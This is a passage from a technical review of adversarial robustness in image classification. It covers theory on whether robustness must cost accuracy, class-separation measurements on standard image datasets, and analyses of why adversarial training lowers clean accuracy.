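For example, suppose the first coordinate has means ±2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has means ±0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Either coordinate alone would give an error of 2.3%. The Bayes classifier gives the second coordinate four times the weight of the first because it varies much less. But an adversary with a budget of 1 can shift the second coordinate by twice the size of its mean, so the best classifier under attack gives it only about half the weight of the first. Switching from the Bayes classifier to this one lowers the error under attack from 53% to 13% but raises the standard risk from 0.23% to 1.25%.

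For an L∞ adversary, equal classes and independent coordinates, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that the two classifiers coincide only if all the nonzero entries of μ have the same size, which must be at least ε. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice. But the resulting increase in standard risk can be tiny. With μ = (2, 1), unit variances and ε = 0.5, the weights change from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), and the standard risk rises from 1.27% to 1.34%.

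With a third class, the standard risk can rise much more. Dobriban and colleagues study three normal classes in a row and classifiers that assign the middle class an interval. If the interval is no wider than 2ε, the adversary can push every input out of it, so dropping the middle class works better. If the three classes are equally large and have means −2, 0 and 2, the best thresholds stay at the Bayes classifier's values, −1 and 1, for budgets up to about 0.41. Just above that budget, both thresholds jump to 0 and the standard risk rises from 21% to 35%.

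### Adversarial training as a penalty on boundary length

Beyond normal distributions there is usually no formula for the best classifier under attack, but there is a general way to see where its boundary goes. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, show that for the 0-or-1 loss and two classes

error under attack = standard risk + ε · Per_ε(f)

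Here ε · Per_ε(f) is the added loss G(f) of the previous section, the probability that f classifies an input correctly but the input lies less than ε from the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a type of perimeter because it is never negative and is submodular, meaning that for any two regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to no more than the sum of the two regions' perimeters. It also depends on the data in a strip along the boundary, so it is usually larger when the boundary is longer or passes through denser data. When the margin condition holds, some Bayes classifier has a perimeter of zero.

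In the example with π = 0.2 and ε = 1, correctly classified inputs in the strip along the Bayes boundary make up 10.5% of the data. Moving the threshold to 0.693 reduces this share to 9.0% but raises the standard risk by just under half a percentage point.

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that if the densities are continuous, the perimeter approaches the ordinary boundary length, weighted by the density of the data at each point, as ε shrinks. At small budgets, the boundary therefore tends to straighten and move towards sparser data. In one dimension there is no length to shorten, so only the density matters. With π = 0.2, the threshold moves right because the total density is still falling at the Bayes threshold of 0.347 and reaches its minimum near 0.47. With equal classes, the density is flat at the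 Bayes threshold of 0, so the threshold stays there.

When the two labels are equally likely throughout a region, there are many Bayes classifiers. Bungert and Stinson show that, under some further conditions, adversarial training selects one with the smallest weighted boundary length as the adversary's budget goes to zero.

### How far the boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson's rates of ε and √ε for overlapping classes come from this geometric picture. Morris and colleagues compare all measurable classifiers, whereas Tsipras and colleagues and Nakkiran compare linear classifiers in their constructions where robustness and accuracy conflict.

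Let ρ₊ and ρ₋ be the densities of the two classes, weighted by class size. Besides the assumptions already given, the theorem requires both to be continuous and, near the Bayes boundary, to change no faster than some fixed rate. The two Gaussian classes meet all these requirements.

The theorem measures displacement by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either classifier's positive region to the other's positive region. The √ε rate applies to any Lipschitz boundary, which may have corners but not infinitely sharp spikes. In the one-dimensional example, the displacement is qε/(2μ(μ − ε)), which is of order ε for small budgets.

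Two simplified calculations by Morris and colleagues suggest that no better rates are possible. Both use a penalty of ε times the ordinary boundary length and a misclassification loss that grows with a point's distance from the Bayes boundary. If the Bayes classifier labels a disc of radius 1 as positive, shrinking the disc's radius by r shortens its boundary by 2πr and reduces the penalty by 2πεr. It also misclassifies a ring, which adds about πr² to the loss, so the best r is about ε. At a right-angled corner, rounding off the tip at scale r reduces the penalty by a multiple of εr. The removed area is of order r² and its points lie up to order r from the boundary, so the added loss is of order r³. The two changes balance when r is of order √ε.

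The proof works by cutting balls out of a classifier's positive region. Suppose that the positive region of a minimizer extends a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary. The negative label is more probable there by at least a multiple of D, so cutting out a ball of radius r reduces the standard risk by at least order D relative to the ball's volume. The cut also creates new boundary, which adds error under attack of order ε/r relative to the same volume. Since no cut can lower a minimizer's error under attack, D is at most of order ε/r. Near a corner, only a ball of radius comparable to D is sure to stay on the correct side of the Bayes boundary, so D is at most of order √ε. Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so D is at most of order ε.

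What counts as smooth depends on the norm. For an L∞ adversary, a square with sides along the axes qualifies despite its corners.

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) had already proved that the best classifier under attack converges to the Bayes classifier in Hausdorff distance, but with a much weaker rate. Bungert and Stinson's earlier result concerned only the volume on which the two classifiers disagree, which can be tiny even if a thin spike reaches far from the boundary. Morris and Murray's bound on the displacement was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.68 in ten and 0.9985 in 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The new exponents don't depend on d, but the constants do. For a smooth boundary, the constant typically grows in proportion to d.

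### Finite data

Morris and colleagues also prove both rates for a classifier that minimizes the error under attack on n random samples. The result requires a bounded region in which both labels can occur everywhere, with densities above a fixed positive value. The samples must also be dense enough that their typical spacing, roughly (log n / n)^(1/d), is below a multiple of ε^(3/2) for a boundary with corners and slightly below ε² for a smooth one.

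Leaving out constants and logarithms, these requirements come to about ε^(−3d/2) and ε^(−2d) samples. For a smooth boundary and ε = 0.1, that is a million samples in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. Morris and colleagues attribute part of this number to a technical step in the proof, and hope that about one sample in every ball of radius ε would be enough. That would still take 10¹⁰ samples in ten dimensions, and the number for the pixels of a photograph would be far too large to collect. The finite-data theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for image datasets.

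### From displacement to lost accuracy

Morris and colleagues call the displacement "geometric accuracy", although it is a distance, not an error rate. The standard risk rises by the integral of |ρ₊ − ρ₋| over the region between the two boundaries. The increase depends on how much data lies in that region and how unevenly it is split between the two labels.

In the Gaussian example, the two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, so a small displacement of the boundary adds little to the standard risk. As the budget rises from 0.5 to 1, the displacement triples, from 0.116 to 0.347, and the added standard risk grows almost ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.46 percentage points. Under the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, a displacement of order ε adds order ε² to the standard risk within a bounded region. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues obtain the same order for equal Gaussian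 classes under L∞ attack. In the gap between the two squares, the boundary can move without adding any standard risk, because no data lie there.

The opposite happens when the labels change abruptly in a crowded region. In an invented example, inputs lie between −1 and 1 and are labeled −1 below zero and +1 above it, without noise. Half of the data are spread evenly within 0.1 of zero and the other half evenly over the rest. The Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0 and makes no errors on clean inputs, but an adversary that can move each input by up to 0.1 can change its prediction on half of them. Moving the threshold to 0.1 reduces the error under attack to 28%, the lowest any classifier can reach. This shift is smaller than the 0.116 in the Gaussian example, but it raises the standard risk from 0 to 25%.

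## How far apart the classes lie in four image datasets

Image data could resemble either the two separated squares or the two overlapping Gaussian classes. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images with different labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs and cats).

The distances below are measured in the L∞ norm from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The search for the nearest image was exact, so it could not miss a close pair. A handful of duplicated or very noisy images are left out.

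| Dataset | Budget ε in their experiments | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Half the smaller distance | Ratio of that half to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

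The data margin of the sample is half the smaller distance. For CIFAR-10 it is 27/255, more than three times the benchmark budget of 8/255. Yang and colleagues did not compare test images with one another, but *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) found the same margin for the training and test images combined.

MNIST's margin of 0.37 is larger than 0.3, a common budget in experiments, but smaller than 0.4. At 0.4, the adversary can move at least two training digits of different classes onto the same image. Few digits are likely to be affected, since the average distance from a training digit to the nearest digit with a different label is 0.99. No dataset can have an L∞ margin above 0.5, because a uniformly grey image is within 0.5 of every other image.

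The margin is much tighter for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's but fall into a hundred classes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured a smallest distance of 0.067 between training images of different classes. Half of that is about 8.5/255, barely more than 8/255.

These results are of little use for L2 budgets. The L2 distance between two images is at least as large as the largest difference between their corresponding entries, so differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are also at least 0.212 apart in L2. But this guarantees an L2 margin of only half that, 0.106, which is below the benchmark budget of 0.5.

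### The classifier that separation guarantees

Yang and colleagues' existence theorem concerns r-separated data, in which different classes lie at least 2r apart. The proof uses the distances to the classes to construct a classifier that is right everywhere within r of every input. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all inputs that can occur with label i, and dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾) the distance from x to the nearest point of that set. Let

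fᵢ(x) = dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾) / r

and let g(x) be the class i with the smallest fᵢ(x).

Take an input x with label y. It belongs to X⁽ʸ⁾, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so fⱼ(x) ≥ 2 for j ≠ y. Now let the adversary move x to a point x′ at most r away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any set changes by no more than the length of the move, so each fᵢ changes by at most 1. Therefore

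f_y(x′) ≤ 1 ≤ fⱼ(x′)

and g still answers y. The two sides can be equal if the classes are exactly 2r apart and the adversary uses the whole budget. To exclude this tie, the classes must be more than 2r apart.

With the CIFAR-10 distances and a budget of 8/255, the inequality has plenty of slack. A training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from the training images of other classes. After the attack, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and still at least 0.18 from the others.

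The functions fᵢ also change by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so a robust classifier can vary slowly. To check that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained them on the test images as well as the training images. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of test images under attack. This rules out the architecture as the obstacle to robustness, though it proves nothing about performance on unseen images.

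### Label noise and the discarded images

If r is greater than ε, r-separation implies the margin condition, since g can serve as the Bayes classifier. The converse fails because r-separation does not allow label noise. In the two squares, every point can occur with either label, so the sets X⁽⁺¹⁾ and X⁽⁻¹⁾ are identical and the distance between them is zero. The data are therefore not r-separated for any positive r, but they satisfy the margin condition for every budget up to 1.

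The difference matters for the images that Yang and colleagues discarded. In SVHN, one image occurs twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is plainly mislabelled as a 1. These are three of 73,257 training examples. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs occur twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and they also removed two very noisy images. A single pair of duplicates with different labels reduces the smallest distance between classes to zero or nearly zero.

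The margin condition depends only on the more probable label at each point, so one can ignore labelling mistakes when testing it. But discarding an image that really is halfway between a cat and a dog could hide a violation, because the image may lie on the boundary between the classes.

*OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) looked in other datasets for duplicate images with conflicting labels. It found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100, and 8 among 40,000 images of the full ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 duplicates would make the smallest distance between its classes zero, so the 0.067 that Park and colleagues report presumably leaves them out.

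### How many images stand in the way

The smallest distance between classes can depend on a single pair of images, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy could be lost when the budget exceeds the margin. A better guide is Głuch and Urbanke's measure, the share of the data one must delete to leave the classes 2ε apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to compute this share for two classes.

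Suppose we take k images from each of two classes and draw a line between any two images of different classes that are at most 2ε apart. By the midpoint argument, any classifier misclassifies at least one end of every line under attack. Conversely, if we remove a set of images that includes at least one end of every line, the remaining images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, and the distance rule classifies them all correctly under attack. The lowest possible error under attack is therefore the size of the smallest such set divided by 2k.

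This set is the same size as the largest set of lines that share no endpoint, by a theorem of König and Egerváry, and a standard matching algorithm finds that size quickly. For example, suppose there are 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens, and one three lies close to fifty sevens. The fifty lines all share an endpoint, so deleting that three is enough and the lowest error is 1/4,000. If instead fifty different threes each lie close to a different seven, the lowest error is 50/4,000, or 1.25%, even though the smallest distance between a three and a seven could be the same in both cases.

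For general distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues express the result as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Moving mass by up to 2ε is free, and moving it any farther costs 1 per unit of mass. If C is the lowest total cost between two equally frequent classes, then

lowest error under attack = (1 − C)/2

The lowest error ranges from 0, when no mass can move at zero cost and C is 1, to the error of guessing, when all of it can and C is 0.

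Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Under L∞, they found the classes so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under L2, the bound rises with the budget, and reducing the best classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

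*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* presents a similar calculation for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It finds lowest risks above zero and presents this as evidence that perfect accuracy under attack is impossible even on the training set. Yang and colleagues cite the same work as finding a lowest error of zero at typical budgets. The two readings are compatible. No two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are closer than 0.212 in L∞, so the lowest error on that training set is zero for every L∞ budget below 0.106. Values above zero require a larger budget, another norm or additional images, and the calculation included versions of the datasets enlarged with altered copies.

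With more than two classes, considering only pairs of images can underestimate the error an adversary can force. If three images from three different classes all lie within ε of one point, the adversary can move all three there, and a classifier gets at most one of them right, an error of at least 2/3. Pairing two of the images and leaving out the third would prove an error of only 1/3. A calculation for ten classes must therefore consider groups of up to ten images, and the number of possible groups grows rapidly with group size.

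García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found that the larger groups can be ignored without harm, and demonstrated the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds from the 0-or-1 loss to losses used to train networks, such as cross-entropy, the multiclass form of the logistic loss.

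### From the sample to the distribution

These calculations cover a finite set of images, whereas the existence theorem and the margin condition concern everything the data distribution can produce. The sample can only overestimate the distance between the class regions, since adding images can only reduce the smallest distance found. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that even if the regions come close somewhere, images there must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

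In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is within 2ε = 0.063 of a differently labeled image among the 50,000 training images. If more than 0.03% of new images were that close, a test set of this size would have a more than 95% chance of containing at least one. So new images are rarely that close to a training image from another class. But the margin condition requires distance from the whole region that another class occupies, and the training images are only scattered points in that region.

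Yang and colleagues' own control experiment shows how much this matters. They gave every image a random label and measured the distances again.

| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set, random labels | Smallest distance from test to training set, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
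| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The comparison with random labels was meant to show that real classes are farther apart than arbitrary groups of images, and the smallest distances are larger with the real labels. But MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass the separation test even with random labels. Randomly labelled classes occupy the same region, and no classifier can predict the labels of new images better than chance. A sample can therefore look well separated at a budget of 8/255 even when the classes in the underlying distribution are not separated.

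This is because hardly any two CIFAR-10 images are within 0.063 of each other, whatever their labels. The L∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences in pixel values, so two images are far apart if even one value differs greatly. Siedel and colleagues expect large L∞ distances between images for this reason.

The real labels do add some information. In CIFAR-10, any two images between 0.098 and 0.212 apart belong to the same class, as one would expect if the classes were truly separated. But this concerns only the closest pairs in the dataset, and even these are more than 2ε apart.

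A related problem arises in building the classifier from the existence theorem, because its rule uses the distance from x to the full class regions. With only a training set, the rule becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns x the label of the closest training image. Park and colleagues tested this classifier with L∞ distances. Their table lists its "accuracy" as 21% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100, but these are almost certainly error rates. Accuracy should not be lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-100, and their text describes the error as high. If these are error rates, the rule misclassifies about four in five unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. This can happen because a test image may be at least 0.220 from every training image of another class and still be farther from every training image of its own class.

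Park and colleagues conclude that separation is not enough, which is right for anyone who has only a training set. They also conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in pixel space. This does not follow, because the failure of one simple rule on 50,000 images doesn't show that no accurate and robust classifier exists.

They propose a stronger requirement called alignment, under which the smallest distance between classes must exceed the largest distance within a class. This is nearly impossible to satisfy in L∞. In all five datasets they measured, some images of the same class differ by 1 at some pixel, which is the maximum possible L∞ distance.

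### Ceilings from estimated class overlap

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) filled the space between the sampled images another way, by estimating a probability density for each class. They reached the opposite conclusion to Yang and colleagues, calculating that no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of only 2/255. As support, they point out that the best *certified* accuracy rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which a proof guarantees the right label throughout the budget.

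The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are 54/255 apart, 27 times this budget, so a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on the images themselves. The disagreement comes from how Zhang and Sun derive a distribution from the images.

They first use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around every training image and adds up the bumps for each class. Where the bumps of two classes overlap, the estimated label is uncertain. They then spread each class out further by convolution, which moves every input to a random point within the budget. Finally, they count a resulting point as an error if it lies within ε of a change in the most probable label or if it carries a less probable label.

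Without the bumps, the other steps would apply to the images themselves, each with its single label. The convolution spreads each class by ε, and the last step reaches ε further, so two classes can interfere only if they are at most 3ε apart, which here is 6/255. No two classes in CIFAR-10 are that close, so the ceiling would be 100%. The entire loss of 32.5 percentage points therefore depends on the bumps, which assign probability to blends of cats and dogs that the dataset doesn't contain. Such blends may occur in the world, but 50,000 images are very few for estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

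The convolution is also questionable. Zhang and Sun start by correctly requiring a classifier to be right at *every* point within the budget, but the convolution describes an input moved at random. Requiring robustness again after this move counts the perturbation twice. For example, the two squares without label noise are 2 apart, so with a budget of 0.8, a dividing line at 0 makes no errors under attack. But after the convolution, some points are only 0.2 from the line, and the formula gives an "irreducible" error of 2.5%.

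Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that image classes are well separated. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about the label is unavoidable. In both this paper and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), they cite CIFAR-10H, a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them.

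This is a good argument against r-separation, which forbids uncertain labels, but not against the margin condition, which permits them. Zhang and Sun also derive a stricter bound that counts an input as a failure if its label is at all uncertain, because no classifier can match both labels. Every label is uncertain in the noisy version of the two squares, so this bound would cap robust accuracy at 0%. The Bayes classifier reaches 70% by the usual measure, for every budget up to 1.

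When the margin condition holds, uncertain labels lower the best possible accuracy by the same amount with and without an adversary. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is at most 5.2%. If that estimate is right and the condition holds at 2/255, some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 94.8%.

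## Why networks lose accuracy even when classes are far apart

In the CIFAR-10 sample, images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as the margin condition requires at a budget of 8/255. Networks trained adversarially at that budget still misclassify more unperturbed photographs than ordinary networks. If the condition holds for all such photographs, not just the sampled ones, then by the theorem of Suggala and colleagues the lower accuracy has three possible causes: too few training images, too narrow a set of classifiers, or training that stops before reaching the minimum. If the condition fails for some photographs outside the sample, the lower accuracy may be unavoidable.

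### Training experiments from 2020

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods meant to make networks robust. Gradient regularization penalizes a loss that changes steeply with the pixels, and locally linear regularization penalizes a loss that curves near an image. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss, and robust self-training, in the version they used, adds the clean loss to it. TRADES comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). It minimizes the clean loss plus a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for an image and for the worst neighbour within the budget.

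They also measured how fast each network's output changes near the data. For every test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change to L∞ size. The local Lipschitz value is the average of these ratios, and a low value means a smooth network. The gaps in the table are training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz value | Clean gap | Robust gap |
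|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Locally linear regularization | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Robust self-training (λ = 2) | 83.9% | 41.8% | 24 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points. The resulting network withstood the attack on 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the methods generalize poorly and that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not inherent. They also argue that robust networks need to be smooth. But smoothness is not enough, because gradient regularization produced a network about as smooth as the adversarially trained one, with half the robust accuracy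 and lower clean accuracy.

The loss of clean accuracy does not correspond to the measured margins either. The data margin relative to the perturbation budget is about as wide on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of the larger of two MNIST networks by only 0.03 points. It reduced clean accuracy by 3.1 points on Restricted ImageNet, where the margin is far wider.

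Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. On SVHN, it helped all three of the most robust methods. For TRADES (β = 6), clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only for TRADES, from 48.6% to 52.3% at β = 6, and fell slightly for the other two. The gap between that TRADES network's robust accuracy on training and test images shrank by 16 points, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images dropped from 91% to 79%. Its clean accuracy was still nine points lower than with ordinary training.

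These figures reflect the methods available in 2020. Researchers have since raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 well above 52%, largely by using bigger networks and extra training images, many of them from generative models.

### Too few training examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already found a robust gap of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. They proved that a shortage of examples alone can cause such a gap. Their proof uses a model in which each class is a Gaussian in d dimensions whose mean the learner does not know.

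Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, with means of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class and a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies a single example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new positive input, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one input in a thousand. But its weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4.1, whereas the ideal weights are all 1. An adversary that can change each coordinate by 0.5 lowers the score by about 20,000, so the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise shrinks, the same attack lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the error under attack falls below 1%.

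Strictly speaking, two Gaussian classes always violate the margin condition. But here the probability that an allowed perturbation can move an input across the Bayes boundary is below 10⁻²³, so the violation cannot explain the failure. In general, Schmidt and colleagues show that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for robustness when ε is not tiny, and that every learning method needs at least roughly ε²√d / log d. By contrast, one example is enough for a clean error of 1%.

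They also suggest that MNIST is easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can round each one and erase a small perturbation. In a model with binary inputs, a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

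This model explains low robust accuracy but not the drop in clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues trace that drop to finite data as well. Adding perturbed copies of the training examples can make a classifier worse on clean inputs even when every copy has the correct label.

Adding a correctly labeled perturbed example can increase a model's error, as a small regression problem shows. Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₂, a third input x₃ has no effect, and the only training example is (1, 0, 0) with output 1. The fit with the smallest weights predicts x₁. If we add the perturbed copy (1.1, −0.1, 0.1), whose true output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples predict x₁ + x₂/2 − x₃/2. When the inputs are independent with mean zero, and x₂ has variance 1 and x₃ variance 10, the mean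 squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With three linearly independent training examples, the fit would recover the true rule with or without the perturbed copy.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training with unlabelled data. An ordinary model labels extra inputs, and the robust model has to stay close to those labels while fitting the perturbed examples. In the small problem, this reduces the error to 0.09, below that of the ordinary fit. They prove that the method removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Yang and colleagues left out the unlabelled data, so their experiment did not test this remedy.

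*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a result that seems to contradict the finite-data account. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with more images it reduced clean accuracy. If a shortage of data caused the loss of accuracy, more data should reduce that loss. But Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which, for a weak adversary, the loss of accuracy first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero, so the available datasets may be too small to show the second phase.

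Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that a large gap between training and test accuracy is not always harmful. They study linear classifiers trained adversarially until they fit even the mislabelled examples, with a perturbation budget below the margin of the training data. Under their assumptions, both the clean error and the error under attack can still approach the lowest possible values. One assumption is that the number of dimensions exceeds the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training images, so the result does not apply to it directly.

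### Accurate features that an attack can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the data. In their model, the first feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95. The other d features are Gaussian, each with variance 1 and mean η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single Gaussian feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it with 99.9% accuracy.

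An L∞ adversary with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from η to −η. Attacked inputs whose first feature is right then have the same distribution as clean inputs of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong, which make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 1% clean error must be right on at least four fifths of these clean inputs, so it is wrong on at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs. Over all inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error, here 19%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

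Unlimited data would not remove this trade-off, because the margin condition fails for almost all inputs. With these numbers, about 99% of inputs lie within the perturbation budget of a point that the Bayes classifier assigns the other label.

Yang and colleagues reply that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2η and classes that overlap, whereas image classes are far apart compared with the usual budgets. Their reply is sound if the separation extends to photographs outside the datasets, but the measured distances cannot establish that it does. Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that doesn't need overlapping classes. Even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may rely on fragile features for their accuracy and lose some of it when adversarial training removes those features. Their linear classifiers for MNIST fit this description, since the robust one gave no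 weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold.

### Classifiers that are too simple or too small

A trade-off can also appear when the margin condition holds exactly. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considers inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1 and match the label 51% of the time. With 40,001 coordinates, the sign of their sum is wrong on about 0.003% of clean inputs. But the sum averages only 800 in the direction of the label, and an adversary with an L∞ budget of 1/2 can shift it by 20,000.

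Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier is accurate under attack here. A linear classifier that relies on a single value resists the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Rounding every value to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack, so a classifier that does this has an error of 0.003% with or without the attack. This classifier is also a Bayes classifier that satisfies the margin condition, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from allowing only linear classifiers.

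In a second construction, the robust solution is far more complex than rounding. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra coordinate that encodes the label g(z) with a value no larger than the adversary's budget. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate. Because the adversary can erase the coordinate, a robust classifier must compute g from the bits, which can take exponential time if g is hard enough.

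Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* to answer Yang and colleagues. Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. They place points on a grid, spaced at least 2ε apart in all coordinates but the last. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below for the other, so a plane separates the classes. A perturbation smaller than ε can erase this difference, but it can't make one grid point look like another.

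A robust classifier must therefore label each grid point correctly, and those labels may be arbitrary. With ten coordinates and ε = 0.05, the grid has a billion points. Li and colleagues prove that for some labellings the error under attack stays above a fixed value unless the number of network weights grows exponentially with the dimension. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the required number of weights grows exponentially with k instead.

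By contrast, a network needs only about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, to classify N separated training images robustly. Yang and colleagues trained their near-perfect networks with access to the test images, so those networks only had to fit a finite set of images and do not contradict Li and colleagues.

How much this matters for images depends on whether their labels resemble an arbitrary pattern on a grid. Nakkiran assumes that robust image classifiers exist because people appear to be robust, which suggests that images are much easier than the worst case. Some evidence also suggests that network size matters at moderate scales. Suggala and colleagues adversarially trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small perturbation budgets, and clean error fell as the networks grew.

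Even when a modest network could represent the data, there may be too few training examples to find it. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that for some distributions, the number of examples needed to generalize exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the data.

### Updates that never settle

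Training can also fail to find a good solution that the network can represent. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study linear classifiers trained by alternating between finding the worst perturbations for the current classifier and fitting a new classifier to the perturbed data.

Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, and the attack can shift it by up to 0.15. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack moves the positive class's mean to −0.05, and the next classifier will not give it a positive weight. If the next classifier gives it a negative weight, the attack moves that mean to 0.25, and the following classifier will not give it a negative weight. With many such features, the weights never converge. In an experiment on synthetic data,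 this process produced a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Directly minimizing the worst-case loss gives such features no weight.

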